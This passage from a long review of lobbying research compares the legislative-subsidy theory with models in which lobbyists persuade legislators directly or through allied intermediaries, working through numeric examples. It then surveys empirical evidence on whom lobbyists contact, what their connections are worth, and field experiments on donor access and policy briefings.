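Hall and Deardorff offer the theory as a complement to exchange and persuasion. They expect lobbyists to approach undecided legislators directly before a close vote, but help for allies can matter even then. A lobbyist can tell Lind which members are wavering and what worries each one, then leave her to talk to them. A study that compares members' votes with lobbyists' visits to them would miss this influence, because the members whose votes changed may never have met the lobbyist.

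Public campaigns, such as the lung charity's, change legislators' preferences instead. A friendly legislator works harder so that she can convincingly claim credit for any progress, and an opponent keeps a lower profile so that voters will find it harder to trace any harm to him.

In the appendix, a campaign of this kind raises *w*, the weight on the issue, and Hall and Deardorff write that this has almost the same effect as a lower price. For a friendly legislator, however, their equations imply more effort only when σ is above 1. The ratio of progress on the issue to progress on everything else is *w*^(σ−1)/*p*^σ. If σ = 0.5, quadrupling *w* halves the ratio, so a successful campaign would make an ally work less on the issue. This happens because *w* multiplies *A* itself, so each unit of progress counts for more, and a legislator who wants balance across her issues needs fewer units. Applying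 the weight to *A*^ρ instead would remove the problem, so the flaw seems to be in the formula rather than in the argument about campaigns.

Hall and Deardorff suspect that campaign contributions have little direct effect on legislators' effort once researchers take lobbying into account. A few hundred dollars might instead confirm that a group and a legislator are on the same side, and might get a phone call returned. In the subsidy account, the lobbyist uses that call to offer help with something the legislator already cares about, rather than to ask for a favour as in the usual story, and she may feel that she has gained from the conversation. Contributions would thus buy access only to allies, and the result would be more work on a shared aim, with no change in votes.

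If contributions help groups gain access to legislators, that would explain why they are small and go mainly to allies. It would also make the theories harder to tell apart. An ally who works harder after receiving a cheque may be responding to the money, as the "buying time" theory holds, or may have returned the lobbyist's call because of the cheque and then received help with the work. Hall and Deardorff propose testing contributions and lobbying contacts together, to see whether money still predicts effort when contact is held constant.

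### How closely must the aims match?

The theory depends almost entirely on the group and the legislator wanting the same thing. Hall and Deardorff think legislators can usually tell whether a group shares their goals, because most groups have taken public positions in testimony, reports and press releases, and being caught lying can ruin a lobbyist's career. But they concede that a group and a legislator with the same general objective may disagree about the specific policy, and that misleading advice and misused help may then become problems again.

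Suppose Lind and the hospital association both want rural hospitals to stay open. Lind wants to fund only hospitals that keep an emergency room, but the association would prefer no conditions, and its draft amendment leaves hers out. Her aides took the draft because they had no time to write one, so they may not have time to check it closely either and could miss the omission.

Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, in *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, start from this shortage. In their model, a group asks a politician for a favour that may or may not serve her interests, and finding out takes effort. A lobbyist who knows the answer can spare her that effort by bringing her only requests that serve her interests, though he is always tempted to accept a fee for bringing a bad one. If he shares her political views, he has less reason to do so, which gives her more reason to trust him.

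The researchers checked this against disclosures by lobbyists who represent foreign clients and must report which politicians they contact. Lobbyists were more likely to contact politicians who were ideologically close to them. But among the politicians they did contact, they approached the closer ones on behalf of fewer clients, which fits the idea that lobbyists are choosier about what they bring to allies. So trust between allies may depend on the lobbyist holding back some requests, a sacrifice that the subsidy model leaves out.

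Serlin and You estimated the positions of interest groups and legislators from the groups' public stands on bills and the legislators' votes. They also compared the groups' positions with opinion in the legislators' districts. In over 70 percent of lobbying, the group's position was within one standard deviation of the district's, and in over 90 percent it was within one and a half. The groups that lobby also tended to be more centrist than the legislators. Most of these groups and legislators can therefore fairly be called allies, though they could still disagree over many details.

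An ally's own preferences also limit what a group can gain by helping her. In the trade model that Serlin and You use, each district has a tariff it would like for each industry, and the actual tariff is a weighted average of these. Lobbying gives a legislator more weight without changing what she wants. If the friendliest district wants a 12 percent tariff on steel, lobbying cannot push the average above 12 percent. Even that district wants a limited tariff, because its residents buy things made of steel.

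The limit helps explain why Goldberg and Maggi found that the government seemed to put much more weight on public welfare than on contributions. They compared industries that lobbied with industries that didn't. If help for one industry's champion also protects its neighbours, as with the foundries, this comparison makes lobbying look weaker than it is. Serlin and You applied the same method to data generated by their own model and got a weight on public welfare between 7 and 41, even though nobody in the model sells policy for money.

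*The Polarization Effect of Monopsonistic Lobbying* (2025) relaxes the assumption in another way. It treats legislative effort as something that politicians supply and groups demand, and a politician's cost of supplying it rises with her distance from the group's position. A group can therefore get some effort from a politician who only partly agrees with it, but at a higher cost. The paper describes this as a labour market in which a powerful group faces little competition as a buyer, and shows that such a group can polarise politicians' positions even when voters are not polarised. In the original theory, by contrast, positions stay fixed and the group gives its help for free.

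Access to an ally can even hurt a group when the two disagree over specifics. *Access to Proposers and Influence in Collective Policymaking* (Judd 2022) models several politicians who take turns proposing a policy, and a moderate with the decisive vote who accepts a proposal or waits for the next one. A group with access to one of the politicians can sometimes influence what she proposes, either by payment or by a subsidy such as drafting help, and the others know this and adjust.

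Suppose a fairly centrist group has access to a politician who is more extreme than it is. Everyone expects the group to pull her proposals towards the centre, so the moderate has more to gain by waiting and can reject extreme proposals from anyone. This benefits the group. If the politician is more centrist than the group, everyone expects it to pull her proposals away from the centre. The moderate then has less to gain by waiting and accepts worse offers, so politicians on both wings can pass more extreme policies. The group may lose more from those policies than it gains from influencing one ally, and promising not to lobby wouldn't help because nobody would believe it. Judd therefore predicts that centrist groups will seek access to relatively extreme politicians and avoid some who are closer to the middle.

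Allies can also differ over timing. Hall and Deardorff describe a bill whose chances suddenly drop. A single-issue group may lobby its friends harder, while the friends turn to other bills with better prospects. The group then has to supply more help to get the same progress. Their model can't describe this fully because it treats the lobbyist's offer as given and works out only the legislator's response. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019), by Ellis and Groll, lets both sides make choices. Either can gather information or pay for the work of making policy, and the policymaker sometimes acts strategically to induce the lobby to provide a subsidy. An office that asks for a free draft may be too busy to write one, or it may have realised that the lobbyist will do the work if it waits.

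## Theories that combine help and persuasion

If Lind uses the hospital association's memo to win over a colleague, the association has changed a vote by helping an ally. Several formal models study how an ally who receives such help persuades colleagues. In another model, the same gift can both help a policymaker and change her mind.

### Reaching a majority through an ally

A group may need to spend time, favours or campaign money to get a hearing from a legislator. Schnakenberg (2017), in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting*, shows that when access requires such resources, groups prefer to inform allied legislators, who then persuade less sympathetic colleagues. Instead of seeking access to thirty members' offices, the association could brief Lind, who sees those members every week and wants the same bill to pass.

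But if Lind wants what the association wants, her colleagues have as much reason to doubt her as to doubt a lobbyist. The messages in Schnakenberg's model are cheap talk, so colleagues will believe them only if the sender gains nothing by lying. This condition can hold in a legislature because different sets of members can form a majority, and a lobby can aim a different message at each possible winning coalition.

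Suppose three legislators each care only about their own district. A hospital bill would bring $2 million to two of the districts and cost the remaining one $5 million, but none of the three legislators knows which district would lose. Each expects to lose a third of a million dollars on average, since (2 + 2 − 5) ÷ 3 = −1/3, so all three vote no. The association knows which district would lose. If it names that district, the other two legislators vote yes and the bill passes. It has no reason to lie, because the bill would pass whichever district it named. (The example is a simplification, and its numbers are not Schnakenberg's.)

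Nobody has deceived anybody, and a majority gains from every such vote. But because the bill now always passes, each legislator can expect to lose a third of a million dollars, compared with nothing if the association had kept quiet. In this sense, Schnakenberg finds that informational lobbying makes legislators worse off on average, judged before anyone knows who will be in the winning coalition. They would do better to agree in advance to ignore the association, but two of them would want to break the agreement once they learned they were the winners.

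The result depends on majority rule, since the losing legislator would block the bill if it needed unanimous support. In this example, the association can change the outcome only when the bill is bad on average, because if the average district stood to gain, all three legislators would vote yes without hearing from anyone. The example leaves out the information real lobbyists supply that improves a bill or stops a harmful one.

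Private messages can give a group a further advantage. Awad (2024) explains in *Understanding influence in informational lobbying* that legislators who hear different things don't know which winning coalition they belong to or whether their own vote will be decisive, and that a group can exploit this uncertainty.

### How friendly should the intermediary be?

Awad (2020), in *Persuasive Lobbying with Allied Legislators*, argues that a group may go through a friendly legislator because the legislator can present evidence more favourably than the group could by itself. This reason applies even when the group has access to every office, a case that costly access cannot explain.

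Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how much good the hospital bill would do, and every score is equally likely. Only the association has a study that reveals the score. The association can show or withhold the study but can't alter it. Five legislators each want the bill to pass only if the score is high enough.

| Legislator | Lowest score at which they want the bill | Average score if they endorse it |
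|---|---|---|
| Lind | 10 | 55 |
| Marsh | 30 | 65 |
| Dunn | 60 | 80 |
| Reyes | 75 | 87.5 |
| Stone | 90 | 95 |

Without evidence, everyone expects a score of 50, so Lind and Marsh vote yes, the other three vote no, and the bill fails. Dunn, in the middle, has the deciding vote. If the association publishes its study, the bill passes whenever the score is at least 60, which happens 40 percent of the time.

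The association could instead show the study only to Marsh, who then tells his colleagues whether he supports the bill. He endorses the bill if the score is 30 or more. Dunn infers from his endorsement that the score is between 30 and 100, or 65 on average. That is above her minimum of 60, so she votes yes, and the bill now passes 70 percent of the time.

Lind would endorse the bill even more readily, but her endorsement implies an average of only 55, and Dunn would still vote no. The best intermediary would have a minimum of 20, because an endorsement would then imply an average of exactly 60. In general, an intermediary with minimum *c*_j can persuade a deciding voter with minimum *c*_M if

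(*c*_j + 100)/2 ≥ *c*_M.

An intermediary's value therefore rises with friendliness up to this limit and then drops to zero.

Dunn can believe Marsh's claim that the score is above 30 because Marsh would have opposed the bill if the score had been 20. The same claim from the association would give Dunn no information, because the association wants the bill to pass whatever the study found.

The association gains from this at Dunn's expense. When the score is between 30 and 60, she votes for a bill she would have rejected if she had read the study. She is still better off on average than with no information, but an intermediary at exactly 20 would eliminate that gain.

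Dunn could ask Marsh for the study. Awad and Minaudier (2022) acknowledge in *Friendly Lobbying under Time Pressure* that if intermediaries could pass on the evidence itself, they might have to reveal all of it, in which case private lobbying would gain the group nothing. The argument is therefore strongest when colleagues will accept a summary. That seems plausible for a busy office, but establishing how often legislators follow one another requires evidence such as experiments on cue-taking.

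Competition between groups also limits the advantage. Awad finds that it forces groups to use more moderate intermediaries, and that a group that can persuade a majority directly may be unwilling to pay for access to an intermediary.

These results appear to contradict Hall and Deardorff's theory, in which the association gains most by lobbying Lind, because the two theories measure closeness differently. Hall and Deardorff measure it by effort, while Awad measures it by how little evidence a legislator needs to support the group's policy. A legislator who has worked on hospital payments for ten years and often rejects weak proposals could be both a strong ally and a persuasive messenger. If Lind supports almost any hospital bill, the association might give her drafting help and send its evidence through Marsh.

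### When a chair controls the agenda

Marsh is the association's most useful contact, even though he neither has the deciding vote nor controls the agenda. Awad and Minaudier (2025) examine when this still holds if a chair decides whether the bill gets a vote. The chair knows which legislator the association has access to and can predict the outcome of the vote.

The same five legislators can chair in turn. Their formulas give the following results for three of them.

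| Chair | Chance of passing with public lobbying only | Most useful private contact | Chance of passing with that contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn (minimum 60) | 40 percent | Marsh | 70 percent |
| Reyes (minimum 75) | 40 percent | Nobody | 40 percent |
| Stone (minimum 90) | 0 | Stone | 10 percent |

If Reyes chairs, she would let Dunn decide on published evidence. The bill would then pass only with a score of 60 or more. Scores in that range average 80, which is enough for Reyes. She would not allow a vote that depended on Marsh's endorsement, because an endorsement implies an average score of only 65. Showing Reyes the study privately would be worse for the association than publishing it, since she would bring the bill forward only if the score reached 75.

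Stone doesn't trust Dunn's judgement, because an average of 80 is too low for Stone. It wouldn't help if the association promised to work through someone stricter, say with a minimum of 85. Once the bill was up for a vote, the association could still publish a score of 65 and win Dunn over directly. Stone foresees this and keeps the bill off the agenda. The association's only chance is to show Stone the study first. If he then brings the bill forward, Dunn knows that the score must be at least 90.

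The best legislator to contact depends on the chair, even though all five legislators keep the same opinions. Under one chair it is a moderate ally, and under another it is the firmest opponent. In this model, a legislator who would support the bill without further evidence can be a useful intermediary only if the chair and the deciding voter both have minimums of 75 or lower. On more divisive bills, only opponents are worth meeting privately. This could explain why some studies find that groups lobby their allies and others find that they lobby their opponents.

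It also makes the theory hard to test. A researcher who knows only how close a legislator is to a group cannot predict whether the group would want to meet her, because that also depends on the positions of the chair and the deciding voter on that bill. Awad and Minaudier think the model suits technical questions on which a group has expertise that legislators lack, such as complex financial products, better than it suits civil rights or abortion.

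Doubt about the evidence further narrows the choice of intermediaries. If there is a 20% chance that the association's study is meaningless, Marsh is only just strict enough to persuade Dunn, and he would fail with a less reliable study. But where his endorsement still works, doubt makes it more valuable. With Dunn as chair, the endorsement adds 37.5 percentage points to the bill's chances instead of 30, because doubt weakens public lobbying more than lobbying through Marsh.

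Marsh also benefits, since the bill now passes whenever he wants it to. Awad and Minaudier find that in general a connection is valuable to the legislator exactly when it is valuable to the group. An ally therefore has a reason to take the meeting even without a contribution or free staff work. The intermediary could also be a former politician or aide whom current members trust.

### When waiting is expensive

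In the discussion so far, the association has had its study ready. When London's transport authority put off a decision on Uber's permanent licence for two months, some members of the London Assembly welcomed the chance to get more data from the company, but the chair of its transport committee asked what the authority would learn in two more months that it hadn't learned in the previous fifteen.

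In the time-pressure model, the lobbyist decides at the start how long to investigate and which legislator will see the results. A study that takes all the available time is certain to be accurate, while one that takes half the time has a 50 percent chance of being accurate and otherwise provides no information. Delay hurts the lobbyist and every legislator. A majority can stop the process and vote at any time, so the deciding voter has to expect enough from the study to make waiting worthwhile.

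The table shows the lobbyist's best choices when the deciding voter, like Dunn, has a minimum of 60. It assumes that a colleague with any minimum is available. (The figures are a calculation from the paper's equations.)

| Cost of waiting until the deadline, as a share of the value of a right decision | Intermediary's minimum | Share of available time used | Chance that the decision is right for Dunn |
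|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 percent | 60 percent |
| 10 percent | 30 | 100 percent | 70 percent |
| 20 percent | 44 | 72 percent | 74 percent |
| 30 percent | 59 | 47 percent | 74 percent |
| 35 percent | None: the study is public | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| 45 percent | None: no lobbying | 0 | 60 percent |

When Dunn loses little by waiting, the lobbyist can use a close ally as the intermediary. As she loses more, she will wait only for a more informative endorsement, so the lobbyist has to choose someone closer to her position. At 30 percent, the intermediary is someone who would oppose the bill without further evidence. At 35 percent, the lobbyist does better by making the study public.

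More pressure can also lengthen the process. Once the study is public, the lobbyist can't offer Dunn a more trustworthy messenger, so the only way to keep her waiting is to promise more accurate research, which takes longer. Her decisions are more often right, but she is no better off, because the lobbyist offers just enough accuracy to make her wait, and what she loses by waiting cancels the benefit.

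Opponents who cannot afford their own research can still hinder the lobbyist by organising protests that make delay more damaging for legislators. The lobbyist then has to rely on a more moderate intermediary, who is less likely to endorse the bill. Awad and Minaudier point out that slow research has the same effect. They expect legislators to face more time pressure on new and complex subjects, such as nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, than on the health effects of smoking, even if both were equally urgent.

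Which ally a lobbyist chooses depends on whether the lobbyist can commit to investigating for a set time. A lobbyist who could not commit would stop as soon as the evidence was just good enough to win, and Dunn, expecting this, would refuse to wait. The lobbyist could reassure her by choosing a colleague who is harder to convince than she is, because a short study would never win that colleague's endorsement. Greater urgency would then lead the lobbyist to choose firmer opponents as allies. Hiring a consultancy with a fixed deadline might provide the commitment, but outsiders would rarely know about the deadline.

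### When either side can pay for the research

Ellis and Groll's *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* models one lobby and one policymaker, with no intermediary. Either side can pay for research or policymaking. The lobby always wants reform, while the policymaker wants it only if it is the right policy, which she doesn't know for certain.

Suppose a correct decision on hospitals is worth 10 units to Dunn, who in this model decides alone. A study costs 1 unit and has an 80 percent chance of reaching the right answer, and passing the bill costs 2. If she has plenty of money, she commissions a study when she puts the chance that the bill is right between 39 and 77 percent. Below that range she does nothing, and above it she passes the bill without a study.

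Now suppose she has only 2 units, so that she can't afford both. If she spends 1 on a study and it supports the bill, she is 1 unit short of what she needs to pass it. The association wants the bill and will make up the difference. Dunn knows this in advance, which makes research more attractive, and she now commissions a study anywhere between 34 and 83 percent. Her lack of money has won her a subsidy that a richer policymaker would not receive. (The numbers illustrate the paper's equations.)

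The effect on the association depends on what Dunn already believes. If she thinks the bill has a 36 percent chance of being right, she investigates and passes it 42 percent of the time, whereas she would do nothing if she were richer. If she thinks the chance is 80 percent, she would pass the bill at once if she were richer. Instead she investigates first, which cuts its chance of passing to 68 percent, and the association has to pay part of the cost whenever it passes.

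In that last case, the association would be better off if it had no money to give. Dunn would then know that a study would leave her unable to afford the bill, so she would pass the bill based on her existing beliefs. A lobby may therefore deliberately use up its budget on a study that gives the policymaker little information, so that it can't pay for the consequences of her own research. Ellis and Groll call this the *commitment* motive.

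A 2018 working version of the paper describes three other motives for a lobby to gather information, and the published article counts five in all. The simplest is *persuasion*, in which a favourable study gets a doubtful policymaker to support reform, or at least to look into it. Under *insurance*, the lobby acts first to get two chances at a favourable result. If Dunn starts at 75 percent and investigates alone, the bill passes 65 percent of the time. If the association commissions a study first, the bill passes when the result is favourable, and Dunn still runs her own study when it is not. This raises the chance of passage to 81 percent, assuming that she can afford both the study and the bill. Under *substitution*, the lobby does the research in the policymaker's place because its own study is cheaper or more likely to favour reform.

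These subsidies can also go to former opponents. A policymaker may oppose a bill, change her mind because of a study, and then receive help passing it. In Hall and Deardorff's model, by contrast, legislators' preferences do not change. This difference matters when looking for corruption in lobbying records, because if a policymaker receives help and then switches sides, the lobby may have bought her support or paid for research that convinced her.

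One of the paper's examples is the drug company Merck's campaign for vaccination against the virus that causes cervical cancer. Merck supplied information, mobilised doctors and women legislators, drafted bills and filled gaps in the supply of vaccinations. Within a year, 24 states had bills that would have made the vaccine compulsory for teenage girls. Policymakers admitted that they had relied mostly on Merck's efforts and resources. Because the campaign combined persuasion, help and the use of allies, it fits several theories and isn't evidence for one over the others. The model has only one lobby, so it doesn't cover what happens when a rival offers a competing study.

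### How the predictions differ

Even a single document can be hard to classify. *Understanding influence in informational lobbying* draws its examples from 91 emails that interest groups sent to the Dutch permanent representative in the European Union. Awad suggests treating clearly presented text from a group as a subsidy if the group meant the representative to copy it, and as persuasion if the group meant to change beliefs. But a researcher who finds the same sentences in a later proposal cannot tell from the wording alone whether the official already agreed with them.

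Evidence about which allies groups contact would be more informative. If groups mostly contact the members who already work hardest on an issue, even those whom colleagues ignore, that supports pure subsidy. The intermediary models gain support if groups instead contact moderates whom undecided colleagues trust, and those colleagues later change their votes.

| Account | Whom to contact | What to give | What should change |
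|---|---|---|---|
| Pure subsidy (Hall and Deardorff) | Allies, above all those who put most effort into the issue | Analysis, political intelligence and labour | The allies' effort, with positions as before |
| Direct persuasion | Undecided or wavering legislators | Evidence, or spending that makes a claim credible | The vote of the legislator contacted |
| Schnakenberg | Allies, when access is costly | Information that helps them persuade others | The votes of less friendly colleagues, in whichever coalition can win |
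| Awad | Allies moderate enough for a majority to trust | Evidence they can vouch for without publishing it | The votes of colleagues who hear the endorsement |
| Awad and Minaudier on agenda control | A moderate whom the chair and deciding voter trust, or a very sceptical chair | Private evidence | Whether the bill gets a vote, and then the result |
| Awad and Minaudier on time pressure | Close allies when waiting is cheap, and more moderate legislators as it becomes expensive | Research that is accurate enough to be worth waiting for | When the vote takes place, and its result |
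| Ellis and Groll | Policymakers whom research could sway, and supporters who can't afford to act | Research, or resources for passing the policy | Beliefs, the policymaker's own research, and whether the policy goes ahead |

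## Whom lobbyists contact and what they are paid for

### Allies first, but not only allies

In *Organized Interests and the Decision of Whom to Lobby in Congress*, Hojnacki and Kimball (1998) report that groups go to their allies first when a bill is in committee. For each pair of lobbyist and House committee member, they tested what led the lobbyist to approach that member. Groups with plenty of resources also lobbied undecided members and opponents.

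If lobbying worked by direct persuasion, the order would be reversed, because a group short of time would start with the undecided. But Hall and Deardorff predict no lobbying of opponents, so the richer groups don't fit their theory either. Perhaps those groups had already given their allies as much help as the allies could use. The subsidy equations leave out the limit on how much help an office can use.

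Hojnacki and Kimball give two reasons for a group to lobby its allies first. An ally can shape the bill to suit the group, as in the subsidy theory, and can lobby other members on the group's behalf, as in the intermediary models. Both reasons would lead a lobbyist to the same offices, so contact with allies cannot show which theory is right. A study that sorts legislators only into supporters, undecided members and opponents also cannot test the prediction that strong allies get more attention than weak ones. It would count Lind as a supporter on both rural hospitals and AI test reporting, although she works hard on one and barely at all on the other.

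In their review, de Figueiredo and Richter list studies by Ken Kollman (1997) and by Hojnacki and Kimball (1999) among those that find groups lobby their allies. They also cite the 1999 study for the finding that groups target members who sponsor bills and so help set the agenda. They cite five other studies as evidence that groups also lobby members near the middle.

Some of this disagreement may come from the kind of decision studied. In fights over Supreme Court nominations, Austen-Smith and Wright found support for counteractive lobbying, in which groups defend wavering allies against the other side. A nomination ends in a public vote and has no text to draft or amend, so a lobbyist can do much less for a friendly senator than for an ally on a House committee that is rewriting a bill.

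Hall and Miler (2008) surveyed lobbyists face to face about the Environmental Protection Agency's revision of its air quality standards, a case where there was no vote in Congress to win. When an agency threatens to harm a group, the group may alert friendly legislators and help them intervene. They found that both public interest and business groups did this successfully. Business groups had the advantage, but not because of their much larger campaign contributions. This is some of the better evidence for the subsidy theory, because a legislator can press an agency without first winning over a majority of colleagues, though it relies on lobbyists' own accounts.

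### What a lobbyist loses when a senator leaves

Lobbyists' earnings provide evidence that doesn't depend on interviews. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator fell by 24 percent when that senator left the Senate. The fall was immediate and lasting. In a column about the research, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at $177,000 a year. These lobbyists knew as much about their subject after the senator left as before, so the fall suggests that clients had been paying for more than that knowledge.

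The fall in lobbyists' revenue after a senator's departure was out of line with earlier trends, and it also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures, according to an extract in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). This makes it less likely that the fall was due to other changes at the same time, such as a decline in the party's fortunes. An early version of the paper by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues adds that lobbyists lost more when the senator was senior or sat on powerful committees.

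These results are strong evidence against the view that clients pay only for expertise, but weaker evidence against the subsidy theory, in which much of a lobbyist's work is useful only when combined with the legislator's own. For example, if Senator Ortiz retires, the hospital lobbyist loses the office that turned his drafts into amendments, and he loses more if she chaired a committee.

This explanation accounts less well for how long the fall lasts. Other senators care about rural hospitals, and a specialist who offers useful help should find another ally in a year or two. If he can't, part of what he was selling must have depended on his relationship with Ortiz.

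That part could still have been knowledge. A former aide knows which amendments Ortiz would accept, which of her staff to ask, and which employers in her state she worries about. This is political intelligence, one of the three kinds of help in the subsidy theory, and most of it becomes worthless when Ortiz leaves office. We therefore can't tell from a fall in revenue whether clients were paying for that knowledge or for a friend who would take their calls.

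### Lobbyists who change subjects

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had personally donated to the politician's campaign. The median donation was $500. This measure misses many real ties. Of 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress, only 39 percent had donated to that relative.

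When legislators moved to new committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to take up the new subjects. A lobbyist who had worked on health care might turn to defence because his contact had moved to a defence committee. A lobbyist selling knowledge of health care would have stayed with the subject and looked for a new contact.

Lobbyists' tendency to follow politicians to new subjects was small. Once Bertrand and colleagues allowed for differences between lobbyists and between legislators, a connection added about three shared new subjects for every hundred pairs. In a related test, they found no significant extra overlap between the subjects former aides worked on and those of their old employers. Most of what a lobbyist works on must therefore depend on something else.

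The study counted lobbyists as specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year, measured in dollars, was on the same issue. Most ties were between lobbyists and politicians of the same party, but specialists were more likely than others to have ties across party lines. Informational theories predict this, since a politician learns more by hearing from both sides. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the subsidy theory, because a Republican lobbyist and a Democratic senator can want the same thing for rural hospitals.

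Specialists and well-connected lobbyists both earned more than other lobbyists, but the premium for connections was more consistent. Lobbyists associated with a party earned more when that party was in power, but specialists earned no more when their issue became prominent in Congress. Non-specialists took much of the extra work. Large lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even for subjects such as biotechnology and nuclear energy.

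Lobbyists' fees depend on how scarce their services are as well as how useful. A hospital association, for example, may have plenty of analysts and only need to hire someone whose calls a senator's staff will return. The association would then be paying for a connection, but the senator's office would be receiving analysis. Bertrand and colleagues similarly suggest that connected lobbyists are valuable because they know a politician's constituents well or have earned the politician's trust, which makes them good at passing on information. High fees for connections are therefore weak evidence about what legislators get from lobbyists.

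### The price of being trusted

The gatekeeper model of Hirsch and colleagues, in which lobbyists vet clients' requests for a busy politician, offers an explanation of how trust could produce the premium. Suppose a favour is worth $1 million to a client, and the politician checks four in ten of the requests a particular lobbyist brings and grants the rest. A client whose request would fail a check has a 60 percent chance of success, so it would pay the lobbyist up to $600,000. If she comes to trust the lobbyist more and checks only one request in ten, the same client would pay up to $900,000. (The numbers are an illustration of the paper's formula.)

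The better a lobbyist's reputation for refusing bad requests, the more he is therefore tempted to bring them to the politician. Shared political views help him resist, and having worked for the politician can help too. He can then charge each client more.

The researchers tested the model on 440 foreign lobbying reports, which 108 firms working for 88 foreign governments filed under the Foreign Agents Registration Act between 2007 and 2010. Of all possible pairs of a lobbyist and a politician, only about 2 percent had a recorded contact between the lobbyist and the politician's office. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ideological distance between the two lowered the chance of contact by 1.65 percentage points, which is a large effect given how rare contact was.

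Lobbying firms' six-month fees were about 0.4 percent higher for each additional contact with Congress, and a further 0.5 percent higher if the contact was with an ideologically close politician. But the premium for close politicians shrank and became statistically indistinguishable from zero once the researchers controlled for the firm's size and other characteristics. It persisted only for autocratic clients, for whom each contact with a close politician added more than 2 percent. Politicians have good reason to be suspicious of autocracies, so a trusted lobbyist should be worth more to these clients.

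These records also provide some evidence against the view that former aides sell access to their old employers. Of the 223 lobbyists, 64 had a former boss in Congress, but only 14 of the 2,896 pairs of lobbyists and politicians in contact matched a lobbyist with a former boss. Lobbyists with government experience also brought fewer clients to each politician than others did. But foreign governments are unusual clients because they cannot contribute to campaigns, and helping them can embarrass a politician at the next election. A former aide might therefore contact his old boss only for domestic clients.

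### Do donors get better meetings?

Hall and Deardorff suspect that a contribution does little more than get a group's phone call returned. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, used a field experiment in the summer of 2013 to test whether donors get better access. CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It approached the 191 House members of one party who had not cosponsored the bill and asked each office to meet about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby.

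All the people due to attend had given to political campaigns, but CREDO disclosed this to only 64 randomly chosen offices. Its emails described the group as "local campaign donors" to those offices and as "local constituents" to the other 127. The emails were otherwise the same, and staff followed a script when they answered questions.

| Who met the group | Offices told they were constituents | Offices told they were donors |
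|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4 percent | 7.8 percent |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4 percent | 12.5 percent |
| The member, the chief of staff or another senior aide | 5.6 percent | 18.8 percent |
| Anyone from the office | 43.4 percent | 48.5 percent |

Groups described as donors were more than three times as likely to meet a senior official. The numbers were small, with 12 such meetings among the 64 offices told that the group were donors and 7 among the other 127, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 experiments. Donors were barely more likely to get a meeting of any kind, and that difference could easily be chance, so the description mainly affected who came to the meeting.

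Exchange theory can easily explain this result if offices hoped for money. The donors had not necessarily given to the legislator they were going to meet, so offices may have hoped for a first contribution. Kalla and Broockman point out that officials might instead expect donors to know more about policy, or to share their views. An expectation of shared views would fit Hall and Deardorff's idea that contributions help allies recognise each other. But every office already knew which organisation was asking and which bill it supported, so staff would have learned little more about the visitors' aims from being told they were donors. Money seems the more likely explanation, though the experiment wasn't designed to settle this.

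The visitors were also constituents making a request, not lobbyists offering an analysis or a draft amendment. An office might make time for a lobbyist who offers such help but has never donated. Kalla and Broockman didn't measure whether the meetings influenced policy.

### What disclosure records leave out

Most American lobbying leaves no record like the one for foreign clients. In ordinary quarterly reports, firms name the lobbyists who worked for a client and choose subjects from a list of 79, but give only the total payment, according to Bombardini and Trebbi's *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (2019). Because a single report can cover several subjects and people, Bertrand and colleagues had to estimate each lobbyist's earnings by dividing the payment equally among everyone named, so a former senator who made one phone call would get the same share as an analyst who spent a month on a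 cost estimate.

Bertrand and colleagues, like Serlin and You, had to infer contacts from lobbyists' campaign donations. People tend to give to politicians they agree with, so this method will tend to find lobbyists in contact with allies, even if they spend many of their working hours with others. The foreign-agent records avoid that problem, but they identify the individual lobbyist in only a little over half of the phone calls and meetings.

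Some people who may be lobbying never appear in the reports. D'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2020), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, studied former congressional officials who joined lobbying firms in jobs that could involve lobbying but did not register as lobbyists. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when these officials arrived. The officials may have brought contacts or knowledge of how particular offices work, and researchers who study only registered lobbyists would credit these to the officials' colleagues.

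The ordinary reports also leave out what the lobbyist gave the legislator. If the hospital association's lobbyist drafts an amendment for Lind one week and asks Dunn for her vote the next, the report lists both as work on health issues in the House.

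## Whether a lobbyist's help changes what legislators do

A legislator who receives a lobbyist's memo and then makes a speech might have made the speech anyway. Lobbyists choose whom to help, and they may well choose people who were already likely to act, so simply comparing legislators who got help with those who didn't can mislead. Some researchers have avoided this problem by randomly choosing who receives information or which bills it covers.

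Most of their experiments count how often legislators publicly support a bill, usually by cosponsoring it, which means adding their names to a colleague's bill. Because signing takes seconds, these experiments are better at detecting changes in position than changes in effort. However, an ally who had no time to read a bill may also sign it once somebody has read it for her.

### Briefings from inside the legislature

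In early 2015 Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, interned for a southern state legislature's veterans' caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' issues. He wrote one-page reports on 16 bills, covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. He briefed 76 of the 99 members of the lower house, each on four bills that he picked at random. One bill concerned a state scholarship that ended after a fixed number of credit hours. Students training to be military officers reached the limit early because they had to take extra courses, and the bill would have excluded those courses from the limit.

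*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that the briefings raised cosponsorship by about 60 percent. The fuller account in Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), gives the rates: legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the rest. The increase is therefore about five percentage points, or one extra cosponsor for every 20 briefings on a bill. Because every legislator was briefed on some bills and not others, differences between legislators can't explain the result.

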